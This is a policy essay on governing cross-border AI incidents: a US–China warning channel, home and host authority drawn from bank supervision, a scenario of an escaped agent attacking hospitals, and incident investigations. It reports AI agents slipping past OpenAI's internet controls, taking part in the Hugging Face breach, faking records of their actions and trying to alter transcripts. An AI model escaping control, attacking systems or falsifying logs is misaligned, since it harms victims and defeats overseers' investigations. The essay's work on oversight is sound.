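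The two reached this agreement despite wanting different kinds of governance. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Two days after the announcement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance, but that China was also willing to use the dialogue with the United States (Wu Mengtong and Feng Xinran, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*, Xinhua, 2026). China may be forum-shopping, since it has allies at the UN that it would not have in bilateral talks. But it can use both channels, and a warning system needs much less agreement than global rules do.

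Most of the practical details are still missing. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Several other questions matter as much:

- What counts as an incident? Without a threshold, one side might report an escaped agent and the other might wait until people had died.
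- Does an alert require a known culprit? Bessent spoke of each side warning about serious incidents involving its own models, which might not cover agents of unknown origin, like those that attacked Hugging Face.
- How would the governments find out? No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report an escape, so Washington might have nothing to send.
- Who else hears? Neither announcement promised to pass warnings on to other countries, although an agent could easily harm Australia or Brazil first.

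The Treasury may also be poorly suited to its role in the channel. The channel grew out of economic talks, and tariff negotiators are unlikely to be the best people to read an AI agent's logs. The Treasury could hand the work to a cyber agency, but neither government has announced such a step.

It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents met on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions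 neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel.

The next day Bessent described a different result. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Officials may have held the dialogue without announcing it. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they had already discussed AI alongside the trade consultations in September. That may be why both governments called the November session the "next" exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

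On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Encouragingly, the meeting went ahead, and Xi still asked for more coordination on AI safety.

### The record of earlier US–China lines

The two governments agreed on a direct line between their presidents in 1998, one between their defence ministries in 2008, and a hotline for cybercrime in 2015. Calls on such lines have not always been answered.

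| Incident | Contact between the governments |
|---|---|
| May 1999: American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week |
| April 2001: a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | American diplomats in Beijing could not reach senior Chinese officials for many hours |
| October 2020 and January 2021: Chinese commanders fear a US attack | The top US general, Mark Milley, phones his Chinese counterpart to reassure him |
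| August 2022: Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | China cancels several military dialogues, which resume after the presidents meet in November 2023 |
| February 2023: the US shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declines a call from his American counterpart |

The calls that failed came when one country blamed the other for something that had just happened. Answering could have looked like weakness, and Chinese officials probably needed instructions from the leadership before they could say anything. Milley's calls went through when he was offering reassurance and did not need an apology or a concession. This is a small and selective set of cases, and confidential calls that prevented a crisis may never have become public. Still, the lines seem least dependable when the two countries are already in dispute.

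An AI incident could be either kind of case. If an agent escaped from a laboratory and attacked networks in both countries, the two governments would have a common problem, as the navies off Somalia did. If an agent running on Chinese servers attacked American hospitals, the US government might suspect a state operation, and the first call between the governments could sound like an accusation.

The military lines face the same difficulty, and the governments are trying to improve them too. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). As the Washington summit ended, analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). In its full title, they drew the lesson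 for AI that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking".

The easiest way to form that habit would be to let technical staff use the channel for small matters, such as sending a weekly test message or sharing addresses that suspicious agents had used. Each side would confirm receipt within an hour or so, without needing a minister's permission. The governments could also agree that an alert is not an admission of fault, as the EU's code of practice already provides for companies' reports.

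After the Hugging Face breach, nobody had the job of asking whether a developer's own tests were behind the attack. That question might be the most useful message for one government to send the other. It could ask the other government to check with its developers without accusing anyone, and a reply of "we are checking" would commit that government to very little. If no reply came, the sender could try the two countries' national cyber teams, which both belong to FIRST, or ask a third country such as Singapore to pass the question on.

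## Dividing authority over a developer between its home country and others

A government that learns whose AI agent is attacking its hospitals may still have no power to stop it. The developer's home authority can give the company orders, but the harm may fall entirely on other countries. Bank supervisors have faced a similar problem since the 1970s. After each of three bank failures, they revised their agreement on how to divide duties between a bank's home country and the other countries where it does business. Governments have no such agreement for AI, but in June 2026 the United States showed that a home government can cut off customers' access to a model worldwide within hours.

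### Three bank failures

On 26 June 1974, German supervisors closed Herstatt, a medium-sized Cologne bank that traded heavily in foreign currencies. They did so after the German working day had ended, when it was still morning in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in marks and never received the dollars they were owed in return. The New York interbank market came to a standstill, according to *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany* by Citéco, an economics museum in Paris.

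The central banks of the largest economies then set up the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors. Its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), known as the Concordat, set guidelines that made the home country mainly responsible for the solvency of foreign branches, which are legally part of the parent bank. The host country was mainly responsible for the solvency of subsidiaries, which are separate companies, and for liquidity, meaning whether a local office could pay its debts on time.

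Banco Ambrosiano, a Milan bank, fell outside this scheme. It did much of its foreign business through a Luxembourg holding company. The holding company was not legally a bank, so Luxembourg's bank supervisors did not consider it their responsibility, and Italy's could see little of what it did. When Ambrosiano collapsed in 1982, its rescuers excluded the holding company and the foreign affiliates from the rescue, according to *Banco Ambrosiano*, a Camera dei deputati document on the Italian parliament's website. The holding company defaulted, and its foreign lenders found that neither country accepted responsibility for it.

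The Basel Committee's *Principles for the supervision of banks’ foreign establishments* (1983) responded by recommending that home supervisors examine a banking group's worldwide business as a whole. They should also ensure that someone supervised any holding company in the middle of a group, or forbid the bank to have one. If a host country could not supervise a local office properly, the home country should do more itself or press the bank to leave. If the home country's supervision was inadequate, the host should discourage or forbid the bank's operations. The recommendations were not binding, and the committee acknowledged that bank secrecy laws could keep a home supervisor from seeing the whole group.

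The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed that the recommendations could do little without a capable home supervisor. BCCI operated in about 70 countries. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers worked mostly in London. Luxembourg could not supervise a group that did almost all its business elsewhere, and no other country took on the job.

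Supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland formed a "college" to watch the bank BCCI together, and others joined later. According to a government answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, the supervisors had wanted a better view of the group for some time, BCCI's appointment of a single auditor in late 1987 made this easier, and the college first met in May 1988. The members could compare what they knew, but none had authority over the whole bank. In June 1991 the auditor reported fraud on a huge scale, and on 5 July supervisors in several countries closed most of the bank. Hong Kong let its local BCCI bank open the next morning, a Saturday, and closed it on Monday.

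Countries also disagreed about how to divide a failed bank's assets. The United States wound up a foreign bank's local branches separately and sent the home country's liquidator only what was left over. Britain and Luxembourg treated a branch as part of a single bank, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee.

In the year after BCCI closed, the Basel Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992) set four conditions for cross-border banking:

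1. A home authority must be capable of supervising the whole group.
2. Home and host must both consent before a bank opens an office abroad.
3. The home authority must be able to collect information from the foreign offices.
4. If any of these conditions is not met, the host can restrict the bank or keep it out.

Under the standards, a supervisor that thinks the usual division of duties does not suit a particular bank must raise the matter with the other country. If it stays silent, it has accepted its duties under the Concordat and cannot later excuse itself by claiming that the division was unclear.

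| Rules | Prompted by | Main home duty | Main host duty or power | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Herstatt | Solvency of branches | Liquidity, and solvency of subsidiaries | Holding companies that were not banks |
| 1983 | Ambrosiano | Supervision of the whole group | Supervision of local offices; discouraging or forbidding badly supervised banks | What to do with a group that had no capable home supervisor |
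| 1992 | BCCI | Proven ability to supervise the group | Checking the home supervisor before letting the bank in | Banks that share owners but have no common parent |

Some of the gaps persisted. The BIS later warned about "shell branches", which existed mainly to record transactions, and about parent banks in poorly regulated financial centres. Still, each revision made it harder for a bank to operate without anyone being responsible for it.

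### Colleges and crisis management groups

Neither the Concordat nor the 1992 standards settled who would pay when a bank failed. In September 2008 the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to put €11.2 billion into Fortis, a bank that operated in all three countries. The supervisors knew each other well, but each government was answerable to its own taxpayers, and within a week the Dutch government had bought the Dutch parts of the bank.

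Governments then made two kinds of groups standard for large international banks. In a supervisory college, the home supervisor meets with its foreign counterparts in normal times to share information and discuss the bank's risks. A crisis management group prepares for the bank's failure. It also includes central banks, finance ministries and the authorities that would restructure or close the bank. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has called for such a group for each of the world's most important banks since 2011. The members agree in advance what information to exchange and how the home authority would lead. These agreements generally do not override national law, so a host country can still act alone if it thinks the home authority is neglecting local customers.

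The most important test came in March 2023, when Credit Suisse was failing. The Swiss authorities kept their British and American counterparts informed and had a plan ready to restructure the bank. Over a weekend, they instead arranged its sale to UBS, another Swiss bank. The FSB's review that October found that years of joint preparation had helped. It also found that communication with authorities outside the core group needed to improve, and that American securities law could complicate a Swiss restructuring. The FSB was reviewing its own system, however, and because the Swiss never carried out the plan, the case is better evidence that the contacts were useful than that the plan would have worked.

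Silicon Valley Bank, which failed nine days before the Credit Suisse sale, was too small to have a crisis management group. Its British arm had become a separate subsidiary the year before, so the Bank of England had legal power over it and sold it to HSBC for £1 by the following Monday morning. Its Cayman Islands office was only a branch. The American authorities protected all depositors in the United States but not those in the Cayman branch, who had to file claims alongside other creditors. Host countries did best where they had a legal entity they could control without the home country's help.

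An AI host country could seek a similar advantage by requiring a local company to run the model on local servers and to switch it off when ordered. The prime minister of Barbados supported something close to this, a kill switch as a condition of sale. This requirement would make smaller countries more expensive to serve, and a shutdown order would only work on the copies that the local company runs.

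### Powers to stop an AI system

| Authority | What it can order | Main limit | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Keeping a general-purpose model off the EU market | Does not reach a model that runs only outside the EU market | No restriction announced, only requests for information |
| US Commerce Department | Stopping foreign access to a model | Does not by itself forbid Americans to run the model | Against two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
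| US state attorneys general | Can demand documents and ask courts for fines or injunctions | Usually need a breach of state law | Subpoenas and a demand that xAI stop Grok's sexual images |
| Chinese regulators | Suspending a public AI service, or blocking a foreign one | The main AI rules exempt systems not offered to the public | Against thousands of AI products in 2025 |
| Police, courts and cyber regulators | Seizing servers or instructing cloud companies | Mostly reach servers and companies in their own country | Against criminal networks, but in no publicly known case against an escaped AI agent |

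Within the EU, Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities can only ask it to act. This prevents the 27 member states from issuing conflicting orders, but Italy, for example, could not enforce those rules itself if the Commission were slow to act.

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission "may request" a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the company and make binding any promises the company offers. That could take weeks, but under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can also issue an urgent order to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests.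 It needs initial evidence that the company has broken the Act, so it may be unable to issue such an order if an agent escapes from a developer that followed every rule.

The same regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, the servers that host it and everything the developer's own staff can see when it evaluates the model. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

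On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned the power to recall models when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. He said it was for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories asked them to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

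The American government has already gone further by ordering Anthropic, on 12 June 2026, to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for all its customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

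The reasons for the order are disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the government seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness minor. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models. The two concerns could be connected, since a model with weak safeguards would be more useful to those users.

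Allies lost access along with everyone else, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that this had weakened their cyber defences. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) recounts that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to look for and address weaknesses in the models, report any malicious use to the government, and help write standards for later models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

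The case shows that a home government can act within hours. But export law was an awkward tool because it controls who gets access to a technology, and an agent that escapes from a test that Americans are running may involve no foreign user. Anthropic complied but objected, asking for a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. Its objection is self-interested, but such a process would also help other governments, because they would know in advance what evidence Washington needs and whom to send it to.

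American states have weaker powers. California's SB 53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but does not let an official order a shutdown. A state attorney general who wanted one would have to persuade a court that the developer was breaking some other law.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators suspend a service that seriously breaks the law or refuses to correct a fault. Regulators can also have foreign services blocked. In the first months of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, they took action against more than 3,500 AI products. The campaign mostly concerned problems such as face-swapping apps and unlabelled AI content, so it is weak evidence of how they would handle an escaped agent. Like the EU's Act, the Chinese rules exempt systems still in development. But the Chinese government has many other ways to put pressure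 on a company, so it would hardly need these rules to stop a laboratory in Beijing.

Cloud companies can often act without an order, because their terms of service usually let them suspend a customer who is attacking others. If a company refuses, police need a court order or a regulator has to step in. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, mostly puts a cloud company under the jurisdiction of the member state where it has its main establishment, so even inside the EU a victim's government may need to ask another country for help. In January 2021, police from eight countries took down Emotet, a network of infected computers. They seized or disrupted hundreds of servers in one operation, but German investigators had been working on the case since 2018.

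### A developer in A, servers in B and victims in C

Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test in country A. It rents servers from a cloud company in country B and uses them to attack hospitals in country C. The model still runs on the developer's computers, and the agent's software in B contacts it at every step. The developer could therefore stop the agent by cutting that connection, but nobody in C knows where the agent came from.

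The times below are invented but plausible for a night when most people answer their phones.

| Step | Who must agree | Time |
|---|---|---|
| C's cyber team traces the attack to servers in B | Nobody outside C | 6 hours |
| C asks for those servers to be shut down | The cloud company, or a court or regulator in B if it refuses | 12 hours |
| B passes on records that identify the developer | B's authorities, under B's privacy law | 24 hours |
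| The developer cuts the connection | The developer, or A's government if it refuses | 6 hours |

If each step has to wait for the one before, the response takes 48 hours. Shutting down the first servers after 18 hours helps, but the agent may have rented others by then. If the number of hospital computers it controls doubles every six hours, the number grows by a factor of

2^(48/6) = 2^8 = 256

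Now suppose C sends one alert to B, A and the other leading developers as soon as it has traced the servers. The cloud company and the developers all start checking at once, and the slowest takes 12 hours. The response ends after 18 hours, by which time the number has grown by a factor of 2^3 = 8. C saves time by asking all the developers instead of waiting for B's records to show which one is responsible.

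The step that needs B's records is also the most likely to take far longer than the table suggests. A 2013 review for President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for digital evidence. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has about 80 parties, provides a quicker route. Its members have contact points on duty at all hours and can have data preserved immediately. If the preserved data show that a company in another country was involved, B must quickly tell C enough to identify that company. But China is not a party, and the convention was written for criminal cases, while a loss of control may not involve a crime.

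Each country could also have a default duty, as bank supervisors do. A's authority would be responsible for the model, B's for the servers, and C's for protecting the hospitals and warning patients. The 1992 rule on silence would be especially useful in B. If A had not objected within two hours, for example, B could have the cloud company pause the suspicious account for a day. Pausing the account is easier to reverse than deleting it, and can preserve evidence. The pause should apply only to that account, because B's own hospitals may be using the same data centre.

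These duties would still leave gaps if the agent moved to another country every few hours. It would then be better for A to act first, since cutting the connection stops the agent wherever its servers are. But this would not work if the agent had taken a copy of the model's weights with it, and the countries with the servers would then have to do most of the work of stopping it.

### Open models, secrecy and unwilling home governments

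Unlike a bank, which always has a head office, a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the copies. Its home authority can supervise testing before the release and perhaps delay it, but afterwards it has no more power over a copy in Brazil than any other foreign government has. The country where the copy runs should then have the main responsibility for stopping it, as the country of incorporation normally does for joint ventures under the 1983 rules. The developer would still be useful as an adviser, because its engineers know how the model behaves.

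Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than it was for banks, because somebody who copies a model's weights can run the model, whereas a supervisor who sees a bank's accounts learns about its customers. Two governments' orders could also conflict. The American order of June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, so if European inspectors had asked to examine Fable 5 that month, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to give them access. The EU could not enforce such a request then, but it can now, and Washington could impose a similar order again. The two governments could avoid this conflict by approving a small group of inspectors in advance, who would examine the model on the developer's premises and take away only their findings.

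Banking rules give a host country leverage over an unwilling home government because a bank usually needs permission to open an office. Countries have similar leverage over AI companies that want to sell there, and the EU's market is large enough to matter to most developers. But an AI agent can attack a hospital in a country where its developer has never sought permission to operate. If the home government refuses to act, C can fine the developer, ban its products or freeze its local assets. Britain did something similar in October 2008, when it froze the assets of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki because Iceland might not repay British savers. That put pressure on Iceland, but the British government still had to compensate the savers. C's quickest remedy would be to ask B to shut down the servers, which does not require A's consent.

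If the agent runs entirely in A, and A refuses to stop it, other countries can do little beyond defending their networks and applying diplomatic pressure. They would need to settle the matter earlier, while the developer still wants access to their markets. Under the 1992 standards, host countries were expected to check a bank's home supervisor before letting the bank in. Before admitting an AI developer, a host country could likewise check whether the developer's home authority has the legal power to stop a model, staff on duty at night, and permission to share what it learns.

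Countries would waste effort if each made these checks separately. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter that Uuk describes asked the EU to support it. If the board resembled the FSB, it could assess the home authorities and publish the results. It probably couldn't make a government stop a developer, but host countries could use its findings when deciding which models to let in.

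## Investigating the cause without a contest over blame

After an AI agent that escaped has been stopped, governments need to find out why it escaped, but the people who know most about the cause are usually the ones the findings could harm most. In aviation, one set of investigators looks for the cause of an accident and another looks for someone to punish. AI has no such arrangement yet. After the Hugging Face breach, outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI by invitation, while regulators and members of Congress were asking whether the company had broken the law.

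### Where blame lands

Christopher Hood, a British political scientist, argued in *The Blame Game* (2011) that people assign blame only when they believe both that somebody could have avoided a harm and that a particular person or body was responsible for it. Officials protect themselves by trying to influence either belief. Hood sorted their methods into presentation (excuses, or changing the subject), agency (arranging for another body to hold formal responsibility) and policy (choosing procedures that are hard to criticise, such as following a checklist to the letter).

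Agency methods matter most for international bodies because governments can use them when dividing up the work, long before anything goes wrong. A government may support giving a task to an international body partly so that it can blame that body later.

In *Multilevel blame games*, Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl (2020) measured who blames whom when EU and national authorities share a policy. They expected politicians to prefer blaming the other level of government, because politicians constantly meet colleagues at their own level and depend on their support. But the accusation also has to be plausible. Few people can follow how the EU reaches a decision, so the body that visibly carries out the decision is the easiest target.

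They tested this on three migration policies that the public widely saw as failures. The EU had made all three in similar ways, but different bodies carried them out. The EU agency Frontex was in charge of border control, while national authorities handled asylum claims. The rule that EU citizens can claim benefits in whichever member state they live in needed no active implementation, because governments only had to refrain from discriminating.

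The two researchers collected 1,040 articles published in nine newspapers between 2010 and 2016. They found 480 statements in which a policymaker blamed somebody for one of the policies, and recorded who was speaking and whether the target was at EU or national level.

| Policy | Who carried it out | National governments' statements that blamed the EU level | EU politicians' and officials' statements that blamed the EU level |
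|---|---|---|---|
| Border control | An EU agency | 77% of 65 | 36% of 47 |
| Asylum | National authorities | 20% of 228 | 7% of 59 |
| Welfare entitlements | Nobody had to | 87% of 55 | 4% of 26 |

Whoever carried out the policy drew blame even from their own side. National governments aimed 80% of their statements about asylum at one another. On welfare, where nobody was visibly carrying out policy, each level almost always blamed the other.

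The newspapers were mostly Austrian, German, Irish and British, and all three cases concern migration. The study also counts accusations, which may differ from what the public believed or who was at fault. *European Blame Games* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues, 2024) extends the research to ten EU policy failures, including some in foreign and environmental policy, but it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for bodies such as the UN.

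If it does hold, then when everyone can see which body made a decision, that body should get the blame. Only the WHO's Director-General can declare a health emergency, so the WHO could hardly blame anyone else for the late declaration on Ebola in 2014. When many governments reach a decision through long consultations, whoever carries it out is more likely to be blamed. And when several bodies each do a small part, it may be that nobody is blamed, as happened after the deaths in the dinghy off Libya.

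AI incidents could easily end that way too. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. The experts noted that a developer knows how its model behaves, while the companies that build products on it see what happens to users, and that contracts typically prevent either side from looking at the other's data. Each can plausibly claim that the harm began elsewhere.

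The research also suggests that a body might refuse to contain an AI incident because it could take the blame for someone else's bad decision. A signed order from one named decision-maker would give it some protection.

### Aviation's Annex 13

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, contains the international rules for investigating air accidents. They date from 1951 and work roughly as follows:

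1. The state where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation, but it can hand the work to another state. If the crash was on the high seas, the state that registered the aircraft leads.
2. The states that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft can each appoint a representative, who may examine the wreckage, see the evidence and suggest questions for witnesses. A state whose citizens died can send an expert with narrower rights.
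3. The lead state sends out a preliminary report within 30 days.
4. It gives the participating states a draft of the final report and usually 60 days to comment. If it rejects a state's comments, that state can have them attached to the report.
5. It publishes the final report within a year if possible.

The only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Investigators may not apportion blame or liability, and they must work separately from any court case. They keep cockpit recordings and witness statements confidential unless a designated authority decides that releasing them is worth the likely harm to future investigations.

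The main weakness is that the lead state may be at fault. In January 2020 Iran's air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied it for three days, then led the investigation, as the rules provided. In its final report, Iran blamed an error by a missile operator. Canadian investigators, whose country had lost 55 citizens, objected that the report did not explain why the operator had been able to fire or why the airspace was open.

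AI incidents would need a different rule for choosing the lead country, because an agent can do harm in twenty countries at once. The developer's home country is the practical choice, since most of the evidence is there. Countries with victims and countries whose servers the agent used could send representatives with full access and the right to attach a dissent. If the home government was involved, for example because it had ordered the test that went wrong, another country should lead.

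### Naming the culprit in Syria

After a deliberate attack, people want to know who did it, and an investigation modelled on Annex 13 would not tell them. The OPCW's chemical weapons inspectors had this problem in Syria, where from 2014 their fact-finding mission could establish that chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. By the end of October 2017 its investigators had blamed the Syrian government's forces for four attacks and Islamic State for two. The worst was a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people.

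The mechanism could continue only if the Council renewed its mandate. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension on 24 October 2017, arguing that the Council should first wait for the Khan Shaykhun report, which was due two days later. After the report came out, Russia called it flawed, partly because the investigators had not visited the town, a trip they had considered too dangerous. Russia vetoed two more extensions in November, and the mechanism closed.

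OPCW members have no veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and its Investigation and Identification Team began work the following year. In its first four reports, the team blamed the Syrian air force for five attacks and Islamic State for one. It cannot prosecute, but it can pass evidence to a UN office that prepares case files for courts. Avoiding the veto did not get the team into Syria, because the government of the time refused it entry.

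A similar team could be useful if a government used AI agents to attack another country's hospitals. Its mandate should not come up for renewal during a case, and no single suspect or ally should be able to end it.

### Alleged biological attacks

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects someone has spread a disease on purpose can ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. The General Assembly established this procedure, the Secretary-General's Mechanism, in 1987. It covers chemical and biological weapons, and the Secretary-General can send a team without the Security Council's approval. But the UN has to assemble each team from lists of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated, and it needs the host country's permission to enter.

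So far the mechanism has mostly dealt with chemical weapons. In 2013 a UN team, with help from the OPCW and the WHO, confirmed that sarin had been used in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, but its mandate did not allow it to name the attacker.

Responsibility would be harder to divide in a biological case because the first patients would probably look like victims of a natural outbreak. The WHO would already be at work when the UN's investigators arrived, and both would need the same patients and blood samples. Doctors want to use a sample quickly, while investigators need a record of everyone who has handled it. The WHO can provide technical support under a 2011 agreement with the UN. But it has good reason to leave the question of guilt to others, since a government that expects an accusation may stop letting WHO doctors in.

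The search for the origin of COVID-19 showed how easily a scientific question becomes a dispute over blame. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group reported that it could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not shared some of the data the group had requested. The group had no mandate to assign blame, but those involved knew its answer would affect who was blamed.

If an AI model had helped the attackers, some of the best evidence would be in its developer's chat logs. Neither the WHO nor the Secretary-General can order a company to hand over its logs, so they would have to ask the company's home government.

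### Who investigated in 2026

The most detailed outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was METR and Redwood Research (2026). Three researchers from the two groups spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises trying to understand how the agents had behaved. They covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, focusing mostly on the final week.

The investigation left out the beginning and end of the incident. Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, noted that agents had first got past OpenAI's internet controls on 26 May, and that the investigators could not examine what happened inside OpenAI's network after 13 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed the activity in the network on 19 July, so the investigation covered about a third of the 55 days from 26 May to 19 July.

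The researchers were limited by the volume of evidence as well as by time. According to METR's account, the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board, so three people could not have read everything themselves. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers used an estimated $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence, and warned that this could weaken the investigation. If the models doing the analysis share a flaw with the models under investigation, they may overlook the same things.

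METR had asked for much more access in a proposal for future cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

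This depth is necessary because an agent's actions alone, such as a break-in, do not reveal why it acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour by AI models, they have mostly found benign explanations.

OpenAI has since made regular outside access somewhat easier. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, on 16 November. He welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than promised.

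The official inquiries in Brussels, Washington and the American states have stronger powers, but they are mainly about whether a company broke the law. Members of Congress have also asked questions, and the Senate subcommittee on disaster management has opened an inquiry. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent external investigation of an incident.

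| Investigation | Who starts it | Main question | Who can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 | State where the aircraft crashed | What caused the accident? | The lead state |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism | UN Security Council | Who carried out the attack? | Any permanent member |
| OPCW's team | OPCW, after its members' vote | Who carried out the attack? | A state that refuses entry |
| Secretary-General's Mechanism | UN Secretary-General | Did somebody use these weapons? | A state that refuses entry |
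| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI, by invitation | How did the agents behave? | OpenAI |
| Regulators and attorneys general | Each authority | Did the company break the law? | The authority's legal powers, and the courts |

No outside body in the table's AI investigations has both the power to demand evidence and the job of explaining the cause. In an article for The Guardian, the LawAI researchers Arnold and Llerena proposed a federal agency that would have both. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real': Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency* describes the model for their proposal, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes and can compel testimony. The AI agency would open a case only when an incident met clear conditions, and would have priority over other agencies to avoid duplicate investigations.

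Congress is considering a bipartisan bill, proposed in November 2026, to create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). An earlier US body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was set up in 2022 but could not compel evidence. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. A new board would need protection against such dismissals, and other countries would want the right to send representatives.

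### The logs and the right to publish

The developer holds most of the evidence, including the agent's reasoning, its commands and the model's weights. Victims and cloud companies have only the traces the agent left on their machines. Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic to release logs, but neither company did, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

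Raw logs can contain working attack methods and stolen passwords, which is a good reason not to publish them but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a qualified investigator. If the company decides what to redact, it may misjudge what is sensitive or remove what is merely embarrassing. METR and Redwood Research stated that, except where their report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that senator Josh Hawley complained the company had "redacted many important details" from its own report. It would be better for the investigator to decide on redactions after hearing the company's objections, and to publish a list of the kinds of information removed.

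Logs can also be wrong. Casar noted that investigators had found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter transcripts. A developer should therefore copy logs, as they are written, to storage that the agents cannot reach.

Future logs may contain less information. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI that it had described its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers feared technical changes would make such investigations harder. He asked what the company had done to assess this (Blumenthal, 2026). Nobody has shown that OpenAI made the changes to avoid scrutiny. But Hood (2007) warned that officials who expect to publish their records may write less down, and a company designing its own logs could also choose to record less.

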